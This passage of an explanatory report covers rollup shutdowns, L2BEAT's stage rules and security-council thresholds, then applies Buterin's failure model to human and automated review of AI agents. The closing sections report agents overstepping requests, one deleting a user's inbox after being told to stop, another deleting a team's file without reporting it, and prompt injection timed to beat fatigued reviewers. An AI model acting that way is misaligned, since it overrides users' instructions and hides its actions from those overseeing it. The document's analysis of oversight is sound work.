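The claims site doesn't cover anything held in a smart contract. Polygon's list of exclusions includes positions in lending and trading applications, assets in other companies' bridges, and wallets that need several people to sign. Polygon tells the owners to contact whoever ran the contract. Smart wallets are contracts too, so Ruth's coins would probably be stuck if she had kept them in one. L2BEAT still counted $9.25 million on the rollup in late October, but that total doesn't separate what wallet owners can claim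 from what is stuck in contracts.

### Why layered claims can't simply be paid out

Polygon left contracts out because a lending pool creates several claims to the same coins, and those claims can be reconciled only while the pool is working.

Suppose Ana deposits 100 ether in a pool and gets 100 receipt tokens. Ben borrows 60 of that ether, leaves 150,000 digital dollars as security, and keeps the ether in his wallet. Ana then puts her receipt tokens into a savings product, which gives her 100 derivative tokens, and Ruth's agent buys all of them. The bridge on Ethereum still holds the original 100 ether.

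| Person | Basis of the claim | Ether claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | She made the deposit | 100 |
| Ben | The ether is in his wallet | 60 |
| Ruth | Her tokens represent the deposit | 100 |
| Total | | 260 |

Ana has sold her claim, so she should get nothing, but a program that paid the original depositors would still pay her. To find Ruth, someone has to trace the receipt tokens through the savings product. The chain can be longer, because people also pledge such tokens as security or wrap them in further products. *When a rollup goes dark* (2026), a commentary from Innowise, a software company that sells blockchain services, notes that there is no universal way to find the final owner.

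That leaves claims for 160 ether. If the rollup were running, Ben would repay his 60 to get his dollars back, and the pool could then pay Ruth in full. Once the sequencer stops, he can't repay. A claims site that reads only wallet balances gives Ben his 60 ether, while the other 40 ether and his dollars stay in the pool. Ruth gets nothing, and she may not know that her agent had moved her money into this kind of product.

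An administrator could try to settle the pool by hand, giving Ruth the 40 ether and using Ben's dollars to buy the missing 60. If the price of ether is $P$ dollars, Ruth receives

$$40 + \min\left(60,\ \frac{150{,}000}{P}\right).$$

If ether is priced at $2,000, the missing ether costs $120,000, so Ruth gets all 100 and Ben gets $30,000 back. At $3,000, Ben's dollars buy only 50 ether, and Ruth is 10 short. A working pool would normally have sold Ben's security before the price rose that far, but a stopped rollup makes no sales and receives no new prices. The administrator therefore has to choose which date's price to use, which determines how the money is split between Ruth and Ben.

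An application can plan for this. Lighter, the exchange with its own escape hatch, calculates an account's total value before it lets the user withdraw anything, according to zkSecurity's audit of the hatch. Polygon, by contrast, would have had to write rules for contracts it neither built nor controlled.

Holders of tokens backed by an issuer may have another way out. A share token from the company Dinari represents a real share, and Dinari can issue a replacement on another blockchain. Dinari ended support for the Blast network in April 2026, partly because it feared the network would shut down, and said in its *Deprecation Notices* that it would move the remaining tokens to Arbitrum One. This resembles Ruth's position with her bank, since the institution that owes her the asset can help her even if the intermediary is gone. But the issuer doesn't have to promise that help. Dinari's *Kinto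 Deprecation* told holders on another closing rollup that later access was "not guaranteed".

### Kinto and Abstract

That rollup was Kinto, which checked the identity of every user. Hackers drained 577 ether in July 2025, and the team couldn't raise enough money to recover. It announced the closure on 7 September and shut down on 30 September, so users had 23 days to withdraw. The Defiant's *Ethereum L2 Kinto Shuts Down after July Exploit as ‘Fundraising Options Disappeared’* reported that the team planned to move leftover balances to a permanent claim contract after the shutdown.

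L2BEAT's *Kinto* rates the rollup Stage 1, the middle of three grades, and records that users could force a transaction into the chain within a day. If the approved proposers became inactive, anyone could take over their role after 12 days and 17 hours. But Kinto's rules rejected any transaction from a user whose identity check was out of date, and would presumably have rejected a forced transaction too.

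L2BEAT reports that the leftover assets were taken out of the bridges and are being redistributed through new contracts rather than through those routes. Six of the eight members of Kinto's security council could change the bridge contracts without notice. This power made it possible to rescue people who had missed the deadline, but it would also have let the council take their money.

An exit path lets users recover what the rollup holds for them, but not what a failed company owes. Protos' *DeFi default* reports that lenders who had put up about $1 million to rescue Kinto were due to get back roughly 76% of it, the first loss for lenders on the platform that arranged the loan.

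Abstract, a rollup for consumer applications, is due to close on 15 December. It gave about two months' notice, and more than 144 applications have to move or shut. Chowdhary (2026), in *Abstract L2 shutdown*, reports that anything still there after the deadline will become inaccessible. Chowdhary also relays complaints from some users that they had to give up the right to join a class action before they could move their funds, but doesn't confirm the terms. If the complaints are accurate, the operator is using its control of the exit to extract a concession, which it could not do if users had a working exit of their own.

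| Rollup | Notice of closing date | Wallet balances left at the end | Assets left in applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKsync Lite | About nine weeks | Claimable, with governance deciding on the remainder | It ran no outside applications |
| Polygon zkEVM | 12 months | Claimable through a site until the end of 2027 | No route through Polygon |
| Kinto | 23 days | Permanent claim planned | Separate claim for some victims of the hack |
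| Abstract | About two months | Inaccessible after the deadline | Inaccessible after the deadline |

Longer notice gives users time to unwind a loan or leave a pool before the shutdown, and no claims site did either for them afterwards. It is harder to say how much Polygon's year of notice helped, because the value on its rollup had already fallen about 80% from its peak at around the time of the announcement, and many users had left on their own.

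### What an exit costs

Ethereum's fee for a claim depends on how much computation it takes, measured in units of gas, and not on how much money is being claimed. The fee in dollars is the number of units used, times the price of each unit in ether, times the price of ether in dollars. If a claim uses 100,000 units and ether is worth $3,000, the fee is $1.50 at a quiet time, with gas at 5 billionths of an ether. When many people leave at once, gas could reach 100 billionths of an ether, which would raise the fee to $30, and a user with $20 would be better off abandoning it. The claim function that ZK Nation describes handles one token at a time, so someone with small amounts of five tokens pays five fees.

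Argent, a wallet company, told its ZKsync Lite customers that some assets were not worth moving. It also advised them to send their money to an ordinary Ethereum wallet, because its own smart wallet incurred higher fees. Customers could pay the rollup's fees only in ether or certain stablecoins, and hardly anyone was left to trade with, so Argent told them to move their other tokens first. Anyone who withdrew their ether first could have been left with tokens and no way to pay to move them.

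ZK Nation explains that anyone may submit a claim to ZKsync Lite's claim contract on a user's behalf, and the money still goes to the recorded owner. A charity, or the operator itself, could therefore pay the fees for people with small balances.

### Outages, and who uses the forced routes

Most of the incidents that Ishmaev and colleagues collected were temporary failures, but forced routes are often too slow to help with these. Lighter's outage, for example, ended within hours, long before its escape hatch could have opened.

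An emergency can also block ordinary withdrawals. Polygon zkEVM stopped processing blocks in March 2024 after its software mishandled a change to Ethereum's most recent blocks, and it entered an emergency state, according to Blockworks' *Polygon unpacks zkEVM outage and ‘emergency’ upgrade*. L2BEAT says that declaring an emergency on Polygon's system pauses the bridge while allowing instant upgrades. After an attack in November 2026, another network, zkLink Nova, reopened withdrawals to five blockchains but not to Ethereum or three others, according to EconoTimes' *zkLink Reopens Five Nova Withdrawal Routes After Contract Attack* (2026). A pause can stop a thief from taking more money, but honest users can't withdraw either until the operator lifts it.

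There is little data on how often people force a transaction or who they are. The closing notices from ZKsync and Polygon give no count. The closures don't provide this data either, because users could leave without forcing a transaction, by the ordinary bridge beforehand and by the operator's new route afterwards. Even Kinto's team, which had gone unpaid since July, stayed to organise the claims. If the team had left, users would have had to rely on the forced routes, and nobody knows how many could have used them.

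## The stages by which rollups reduce trust in their operators

Kinto's unpaid team stayed to return its users' money, but people choosing where to keep their coins can't know in advance whether an operator will do the same. L2BEAT's stages classify rollups by how much users must rely on the operator.

Vitalik Buterin proposed the stages in November 2022, when rollups were launching before their proof systems were ready. If the code had bugs, they relied on a multisig, a contract that acts once a set number of key-holders have signed. In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, Buterin (2022) thought that rollup teams might prefer to keep quiet about this reliance and talk about a future without it, so he defined three stages that would make the differences between rollups public.

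At his Stage 0, a multisig could decide every result without a proof system, but users already had to be able to withdraw without the operator's cooperation. At Stage 1, a working proof system decided the results, but a security council could override it. At Stage 2, nobody could override bug-free code, even if every key-holder agreed.

L2BEAT launched its version in June 2023. Its earlier *Rollup maturity ranking proposal* acknowledged that any such ranking puts projects on a single line, although a project can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. For example, a developer of Starknet, a large ZK rollup, had replied to Buterin that Starknet had used proofs from the start and planned to open up the operator's role last.

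### The present requirements

L2BEAT has revised the rules several times. To reach Stage 0, a project now has to:

- call itself a rollup;
- post its state roots on Ethereum;
- publish there all the data needed to reconstruct its records;
- make the source code of software that can do this available;
- use a proper proof system to accept or reject state roots;
- if it is an optimistic rollup, let at least five outside parties challenge a false root.

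This nearly reverses Buterin's Stage 0, which required an exit but no proofs. The current rules don't require a Stage 0 rollup to let outsiders post state roots, so Ruth might be unable to leave if the operator disappeared.

Stage 1 has one central rule. Bugs aside, the only way to block a withdrawal indefinitely, or to push through an invalid one, must be to compromise at least 75% of the security council. If anyone with enough money or hardware can post state roots, L2BEAT assumes that at least one such proposer is working, but it doesn't assume that this proposer will include everybody's transactions. Stage 1 also has more specific requirements:

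- The council has at least eight members, and at least 75% of them must agree before it can override the code.
- If anyone else can upgrade the contracts, users get an exit window of at least 7 days before the change takes effect.
- An optimistic rollup allows at least 5 days for challenges to a state root.
- The project publishes the code of its proof system, so that outsiders can confirm which program Ethereum is relying on.

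Stage 2 adds stricter limits:

- Anyone can challenge a false state root.
- Users have at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade, even if the rollup's token holders voted for it.
- The security council, if there is one, can act only on errors detected on chain, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. Upgrades that fix such an error can be immediate.
- An optimistic rollup allows at least 7 days for challenges.

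### Who sits on a security council

If $t$ of a council's $n$ members must sign before it can act, any $n - t + 1$ of them can block it by refusing. The smallest council that L2BEAT accepts has eight members, six of whom must sign, so any three can block a decision.

Buterin's proposal required a group of at least this size to come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup. Base, the rollup started by the crypto exchange Coinbase, lists the same requirement for its council. Bankless puts the outside share at 26% or more, which again means at least three members out of eight. The organisation running the rollup then can't force through an upgrade even if all its own people agree.

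L2BEAT counts organisations as well as keys. Suppose a council has 12 keys and needs nine signatures, a threshold of 75% by key count. If one company holds four of the keys, L2BEAT treats it as one member, which leaves nine members. That company and five others can provide nine signatures, so the real threshold is six out of nine, or 67%, and the council fails L2BEAT's test.

The rules also call for members to come from different companies and countries, and for their names or pseudonyms to be public. Base lists its members with their countries and gives them staggered terms. Starknet's 12 members come from 12 organisations, including StarkWare, which developed the rollup. But according to L2BEAT, the Starknet Foundation appoints and can remove the members, who have no fixed terms or elections. Outsiders who owe their seats to the Foundation may find it harder to oppose it.

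### How a bribed minority could defeat users

The central rule of Stage 1 dates from January 2025. Before that, users had to be able to exit without help from "permissioned operators", but it was unclear whether the security council counted as one. L2BEAT's *Stages update* illustrated the problem with an attack on OP Mainnet, where ten of the 13 council members had to agree.

OP Mainnet normally let anyone propose or challenge a state root. In case of a bug, the Optimism Foundation could switch to a mode in which only the Foundation could do either. L2BEAT had at first accepted this, because the council could cancel a false root before it became final. It later realised that the Foundation could do the following:

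1. Switch to the restricted mode, so that outsiders can't challenge.
2. Bribe four council members to do nothing.
3. Post a false state root that gives it the money in the bridge.
4. Wait seven days, while the nine honest members fail to reach ten signatures.
5. Withdraw everything.

Raising the threshold to 13 of 13 would make this easier, since the Foundation would have to bribe only one member. A high threshold protects users when the council might do harm, but endangers them when they need it to prevent harm:

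| Signatures needed | Members who must be corrupt to misuse the power | Members who must refuse to block a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 10 of 13 | 10 | 4 |
| 9 of 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 of 12 | 3 | 10 |

ZKsync Era had the same weakness against censorship. Its administrator could install a filter that rejected transactions by sender, recipient, amount or content. The security council or the token holders could remove the filter by upgrading the contract, but a minority of the council could block the council's upgrade. If the filter rejected Ruth's withdrawal, she would need a supermajority to act on her behalf.

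Under the new rule, users must not depend on a supermajority of the security council to rescue them. The rollup can protect them through code, such as forced inclusion, or by letting a small minority of the council step in. L2BEAT gave projects six months to adapt, and the rule took effect on 31 July 2025. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* now allows only the security council to switch between proof modes, so the Foundation can no longer start the attack alone.

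### Why an emergency pause has to expire

Many rollups let a small team pause withdrawals because it can react to a theft faster than a council of a dozen people. But if only the full council can lift the pause, a blocking minority can make it permanent. L2BEAT therefore requires that a pause by anyone outside the council expire, and that the same team wait through a cooling-off period before pausing again.

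Under Optimism's standard settings, the team can pause OP Mainnet for three months but can't pause again unless the security council resets the mechanism. However, the team can pause one chain and then, shortly before that pause ends, pause all the chains that share the system, for a maximum of six months. Stage 1 rules out an indefinite freeze, but a user can still suffer serious harm during a six-month freeze.

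On Scroll, another ZK rollup, a small multisig could pause the chain with no time limit, but a minority of the security council could unpause it. Users would be permanently stuck only if most of the council refused to unpause it.

Pausing withdrawals can also cancel out an exit window. If an operator can change the contracts with 10 days' notice and pause withdrawals for 30 days, it could announce a hostile change and start the pause on the same day. The change would then take effect before anyone could leave. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* says an upgrade delay has to allow for the length of any pause.

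### What an exit window covers

Users don't get the whole delay before an upgrade as an exit window, because a censoring operator can use up part of it. If the delay is $D$ and it takes up to $d$ to get a censored withdrawal through, the window is

$$W = D - d.$$

Starknet's ordinary upgrades have an eight-day delay. L2BEAT assumes that security council members would need one day to get a censored transaction through, which leaves users exactly the seven days to exit that Stage 1 requires. If the members took five days, users would have three days to exit.

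The council itself can upgrade Starknet immediately, with no exit window, which Stage 1 allows. Holders of most tokens other than ether and Starknet's own have even less protection, because a multisig that needs only two of four signatures can instantly replace the contracts that hold those tokens. In October 2025, L2BEAT's *Stages update proposal* suggested basing the stage only on the system that carries messages between the chains and assessing the token contracts separately. Ruth would then have to check the rating of each token's contract as well as the rollup's stage.

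A rollup's stage also doesn't reflect the risk that parties other than its operators will block withdrawals. L2BEAT rated the exchange dYdX v3 Stage 1 although it supported only USDC, a dollar token whose issuer, Circle, could have blocked anyone's withdrawal. L2BEAT applied the same reasoning to Kinto, where the companies that checked users' identities could prevent them from leaving. An AI agent's user is in a similar position if the agent company lets her leave but her bank has frozen the account.

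Even a 30-day exit window may be too short. *Beyond Stage 2*, an essay on the Ethereum Magicians forum, argues that an exit window protects users less than Ethereum itself does, since no group can stop Ethereum, even with notice. Leaving can cost too much, an application may lock the user's money for longer than the window, and assets created on the rollup may have no safe way to reach Ethereum. The Polygon zkEVM closure supports the point about locked money, since assets remained stuck in applications after a full year's notice. The essay concludes that rollups should be impossible to halt or censor. That would solve the problem for users who want to stay, but such rollups are much harder to build.

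### What if the council never acts?

In late 2025, L2BEAT proposed requiring rollups to meet the central rule of Stage 1 even if their security councils were permanently inactive. It had noticed that some projects were giving council members a role in routine protection and losing interest in building forced inclusion or stronger proof systems.

On Starknet, any three of the 12 council members can jointly post a new state root that includes a censored transaction. The root still needs a valid proof, so they can't use this power to steal. Ten members (83%) would have to refuse before a censored user was stuck, which meets the 75% rule.

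L2BEAT doubted that it would work. The council members need substantial computing equipment to produce the proof and have to coordinate its use, and L2BEAT didn't know whether they could do this in time. The usual operator could also post its own update first and keep the censored transaction out. Nobody had specified how a censored user was supposed to contact the council, so Ruth could have had a right to help from three of 12 people without any way to ask for it.

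Scroll's pause would fail the proposed test too, because it had no expiry date and an inactive council couldn't lift it. On Kinto, only the eight council members could challenge false roots, though any one of them could do so alone. L2BEAT preferred to let anyone challenge, but recognised that this was hard for a small rollup. Kinto's older proof system was vulnerable to delay attacks if anyone could take part, and the developer of the newer system discouraged smaller chains from using it because it required large stakes.

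Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet, Base and Ink already met the proposed standard. They had forced inclusion and open proof systems, and any pause by a group outside the council expired automatically.

A counter-proposal appeared on both L2BEAT's forum and Starknet's. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update* argued for four stages in place of three:

| | L2BEAT's proposal | Counter-proposal |
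|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Users can exit even if the council is inactive | No change, so users may still need the council |
| Stage 2 | Present rules, including 30 days' notice | Users are protected from an inactive council, through forced inclusion with a maximum delay and several sequencers |
| Stage 3 | None | Users are protected from a malicious council, under the present Stage 2 rules |

One of the counter-proposal's two main arguments was that if Stage 1 already required every protection against censorship, Stage 2 would add only tighter control of upgrades. L2BEAT agreed that its proposal would have this effect. The other argument was that forced inclusion is too slow for much of finance. A lending application can sell a borrower's collateral within seconds, so a transaction that takes hours to force through won't save her position. Several sequencers would help, because she could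 turn to another at once.

The argument about speed is sound, but it supports adding sequencers, not making a user's exit depend on council members she may be unable to reach. Starknet also had an interest in keeping a rule it already met.

L2BEAT doesn't appear to have announced a decision. According to the index in its *Methodology & Framework*, the discussion has had no new posts since 22 December 2025. In October 2026, Starknet was still at Stage 1, but L2BEAT had added a notice that Starknet "does not pass the walkaway test". In practice, L2BEAT uses the test as a warning label, not as a condition of Stage 1. The label is useful because Starknet had told its users, in a review of 2025, that the training wheels were off.

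### The rules that did change in 2026

In February, L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* required that outsiders be able to inspect and reproduce the programs behind a rollup's proofs. Projects must also publish the software that generates the proofs, so that users can continue if the project's machines stop, unless the council can be relied on to run it. Some proof systems begin with a cryptographic setup that creates secret values, and anyone who kept those values could forge proofs, so projects can't use a setup that L2BEAT rates red.

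L2BEAT's enforcement is harder to follow. In early July, a preview version of its *Starknet* page showed a 45-day countdown to a downgrade because some of the rollup's programs were unpublished or impossible to reproduce. The countdown would have ended in mid-August, but Starknet was still at Stage 1 in October. By then outsiders could reproduce most of the programs, but L2BEAT still couldn't rule out that one of the programs that check other proofs was faulty. Its page doesn't explain why Starknet kept its grade.

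In April, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* reduced the minimum challenge period for optimistic rollups from seven days to five. The seven-day minimum allowed for an attack in which a majority of the computers that confirm Ethereum's transactions kept challenges off the chain. L2BEAT estimated that people would need six days to detect the attack and move to a new version of Ethereum without the attackers, plus one day to complete the challenge.

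For Stage 1, L2BEAT planned for less extreme attacks. It allows one day in case an attacker bribes those who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out a challenge. The attacker has to pay again for every block, so a challenger who offered a fee of about $14 million could get through within a day even if the attacker were willing to spend $100 billion. The other four days allow for network failures. Buterin had suggested that 12 hours would cover the worst that Ethereum had experienced, and L2BEAT multiplied this by eight.

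Stage 2 kept the seven-day minimum. L2BEAT reasoned that Stage 1 users already face a more likely danger, a council that can change the contracts immediately. The reduction for Stage 1 also resolved an exception for Arbitrum One, which L2BEAT had left at Stage 1 while the change was under discussion, though its challenge period was only six days and eight hours because of a mistaken assumption about the time between Ethereum's blocks.

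### How many rollups have moved up

According to Bankless, only six projects had a proper security council in late 2024. L2BEAT tightened its definition of a rollup in June 2025, and 26 of the 136 projects it reviewed kept their status. By August, eight of the 26 had reached Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, Ink, Kinto, OP Mainnet, Scroll, Starknet and Unichain.

Kinto has since closed. L2BEAT's April 2026 announcement listed five optimistic rollups at Stage 1 (Arbitrum One, Base, Ink, OP Mainnet and Unichain), so with Starknet, at least six of the original eight kept the grade into 2026. Neither source lists a newcomer, though neither gives a full count. Seidl's *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* placed five of 25 networks in its top category in May 2026, but its scale also rewards age and size, and Unichain ranks near the bottom.

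Stage 2 is rarer. Seidl reports that very few rollups have reached it. *Only 2 Out of 50+ L2s Hit Stage 2 Decentralization*, a post on the forum of the infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, counted two in early 2026.

Public grading seems to have changed what some teams built. In September 2024, Buterin announced that he would stop mentioning rollups that weren't decentralised enough (CoinDesk, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin Amps Up Pressure on Layer-2 Networks to Decentralize Further*, 2024). Optimism rewrote its rules on pauses and proofs around the January 2025 principle. But teams can also take the easiest route to a grade. Starknet reached Stage 1 in May 2025 partly by setting up a security council and measures against censorship, according to FXStreet (2025), and L2BEAT later criticised how much those measures depended on the council.

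By February 2026, Buterin thought the original plan to expand Ethereum mainly through rollups needed to change. Sandmark's *Buterin Reframes Ethereum Strategy As Scaling Focus Returns To Base Layer* (2026) says this was because rollups had been slow to decentralise, and because Ethereum itself had become cheaper to use and could handle more activity. BlockEden.xyz quotes him calling the rollups' progress "far slower and more difficult than originally expected". He argued that a network connected to Ethereum only by a multisig bridge was really a separate blockchain.

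Some of the delay is deliberate. Seidl notes that proof systems are extremely complex and that users can lose everything to a bug, so teams keep a council until they trust the code. Buterin's 2022 proposal also advised rollups to remove the training wheels only when they were ready.

### A high stage can still be unsafe

L2BEAT warns that the stages measure decentralisation, not security. A team could launch a Stage 2 rollup with an experimental proof system and unaudited contracts. No operator could steal Ruth's money, but a hacker might, and the council could stop the theft only if code on Ethereum had detected the error. Whether a council makes her safer depends on how likely the code is to fail and how likely the council's members are to be corrupt or compromised.

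Since October 2026, L2BEAT has been testing a separate measure of bug risk, which it calls ossification. A rollup's score is the share of recorded exploits that hit code that had gone unchanged for less time than the rollup's critical contracts have. Starknet scored 33% that month, although its critical contracts had changed on 14 October, because a third of the recorded exploits hit code less than three weeks old.

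New code is therefore especially risky, and an upgrade that fixes one bug can introduce another. A long exit window gives outsiders time to inspect the new code and users time to leave, but the old bug remains in the meantime. In the 2022 discussion, someone asked what would happen if a Stage 2 rollup needed an urgent repair that its rules didn't allow. The reply was "Then we're screwed, and that is a risk that we have to take."

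## How to calculate when a human override makes users safer

A security council can rescue a rollup's users from faulty code, but its members can also make mistakes or steal. Buterin quantified this trade-off in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (May 2025). With some changes, his model also covers people who approve an AI agent's actions.

### Buterin's model

The model compares the chance that a rollup fails at each stage. It assumes that:

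- the proof system fails with probability $p$;
- each council member has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others;
- a member who fails both signs wrong results and refuses to sign correct ones;
- four of seven members can overrule the proof system at Stage 0, six of eight can at Stage 1, and nobody can at Stage 2.

At Stage 0 the council decides everything, so the rollup fails if at least four of the seven members fail:

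$$F_0 = \sum_{i=4}^{7}\binom{7}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{7-i} = 0.002728$$

Each term is the number of ways to choose $i$ members out of seven, times the chance that exactly those members fail.

A Stage 1 rollup can fail in two ways. Six failed members can force through a wrong result even if the proof system works. Or the proof system fails and at least three members fail too, leaving at most five to sign a correction that needs six. The chances of these council failures are

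$$\sum_{i=6}^{8}\binom{8}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{8-i} = 0.00002341, \qquad \sum_{i=3}^{8}\binom{8}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{8-i} = 0.03809.$$

The second matters only when the proof system has failed, so

$$F_1 = 0.00002341 + 0.03809\,p.$$

(This counts some cases twice, but the effect is negligible.) At Stage 2 only the proof system matters, so $F_2 = p$.

| Chance that the proof system fails | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
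|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.273% | 0.764% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.273% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.273% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

Buterin drew these results as curves but didn't say where they cross. The crossing points below are calculations from his formulas, not figures he published. Stages 0 and 1 are equally safe when

$$0.002728 = 0.00002341 + 0.03809\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 7.1\%,$$

and Stages 1 and 2 when

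$$p = 0.00002341 + 0.03809\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.0024\%.$$

Stage 0 is therefore safest if the proof system's chance of failing is above 7.1%, Stage 1 if it is between about 0.0024% and 7.1%, and Stage 2 if it is lower. The lower boundary depends heavily on the assumption that each member has a 10% chance of failing. At 20%, that boundary rises to 0.15%, more than 60 times as high.

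Buterin concluded that rollups should launch at Stage 1 or above, and that moving to Stage 2 too early is a mistake, especially if it takes effort away from improving the proof system. Getting six of the eight members to sign may take too long when a critical bug needs fixing, so he proposed letting any one member delay withdrawals for a week or two. But on his assumptions, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight has failed and could impose a delay for no good reason. Users would then have to wait for their money, but they wouldn't lose it as long as nobody could keep renewing the delay.

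### When the whole council fails together

Council members may collude, or the same attacker may coerce or hack them all. Buterin says the outside members required at Stage 1 reduce this problem but don't solve it.

To see how much it matters, suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole council fails together, and that otherwise the members fail independently as before. This extension isn't Buterin's. The chance of failure at Stage 1 becomes

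$$F_1' = 0.01 + 0.99\,(0.00002341 + 0.03809\,p),$$

which equals $p$ at about 1.04%. A small chance of joint failure thus raises the boundary between Stages 1 and 2 more than 400-fold. As a rule of thumb, a council stops helping once the proof system is about as unlikely to fail as the whole council is.

The boundary between Stages 0 and 1 stays at 7.1% because the same 1% risk affects both councils. Buterin argues that joint failure makes Stages 1 and 2 look better than they do in his chart. For Stage 1, that is true only if its outside members make joint failure less likely than at Stage 0.

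### From a council to a person approving an agent's actions

For an AI agent, let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong and no automatic limit, such as a spending cap, blocks it. The reviewers take the place of the council and might be Ruth herself, staff at the agent company or a second AI system.

Ruth usually reviews alone, and she can only approve or refuse what the agent proposes. She can still do harm by refusing an action she needed. Let $c$ be the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches and $b$ the share of right actions that the reviewer blocks. Without review, the chance of an error is $p$. With review, it is

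$$p\,(1-c) + (1-p)\,b,$$

which is lower than $p$ only if

$$p > \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

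With $c = 0.596$ and $b = 0.059$, the formula gives a threshold of 9.0%. If fewer than about one action in 11 is wrong, these reviewers create more errors than they prevent. They were useful in Yan's test because 39% of the actions were overreach, but an agent that is wrong that often is unlikely to stay in use.

An automated reviewer can have a much lower threshold. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so its threshold is about 0.5%. The tasks were too different from Yan's for a direct comparison. But when an agent is usually right, a reviewer that rarely blocks good actions is more useful than one that catches a few more bad ones.

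### How well people catch an agent's errors

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions in about 11 minutes. People who approve actions all day seem to do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

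Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. However, the company's figures from ordinary use also suggest that users approve requests out of habit. They approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Asking Ruth to approve a plan for the whole insurance claim may therefore get more of her attention than asking about each letter.

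Asking users fewer questions is not enough by itself to make them safer. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting and reading private information. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They got 10.9 requests on average, down from 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for those who reviewed everything. The rule-setters felt about as much in control as everyone else.

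People also struggle to check finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one study, participants spotted between 39% and 65% of wrong answers, depending on how the screen showed the agent's work. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

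One task was to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Ruth could similarly miss an invented repair cost in her insurance claim if the rest of the agent's summary looked sensible.

### Why more reviewers may not help

Buterin's council works well because each member fails only 10% of the time. If its eight members instead missed 40% of wrong actions, as Yan's participants did, and their errors were independent, requiring six objections to stop an action would let through 69% of wrong actions, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. Letting any one member stop an action would catch nearly all the wrong ones, but it would also block 39% of the right ones.

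Reviewers' errors aren't independent either. Among Yan's participants who reviewed everything, 20.6% approved a public post about the user's travels, and 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. If three such people voted, a majority would approve the post 11% of the time and the call 96% of the time. The call was probably harmless, but a harmful action that looked equally helpful would be approved just as often, and adding reviewers would make approval more likely.

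People and software can share blind spots too. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands the software blocked, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it missed, so adding a person would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. If the testers' errors had been independent of the software's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

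### Attackers and deadlines

Buterin multiplies the chance of a proof failure by the chance that the council can't respond, which assumes the two are independent. But an attacker who has found a bug can wait until three council members are unreachable, which raises the chance of no response from 0.03809 towards 1. Stage 1 is then slightly less safe than Stage 2, because the council can still do harm but can't correct the proof failure.

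An attacker can also time an attack to get past an agent's reviewer. The usual method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. If the instructions take effect late in a session, the attacker faces a reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous commands instead of 17%.

Review also has to happen before the action takes effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes cases where an agent carries on after the user tries to stop it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. An approval step is reliable only if separate software blocks the action until the user answers.

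But holding every action back causes trouble when the user is asleep or busy. Suppose Yan's reviewers failed to answer one request in ten. If the agent treated silence as a refusal, the threshold for useful review would rise from 9% to 19%. If it treated silence as approval, the threshold would stay at 9%, but the reviewers would catch fewer wrong actions. Ruth might sensibly let the agent pay her rent if she doesn't answer, but not let it sell coins.

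### Why a cheating rate is not $p$

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that someone might be tempted to use for $p$. They give the share of test runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

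| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rate and $p$ measure different things, so comparing the rate with the thresholds doesn't show whether a human override makes users safer. If the rates were used as $p$, the lowest would fall just under the 1.04% boundary, which would suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is safer without a human override, and the highest would be far above every threshold calculated so far.

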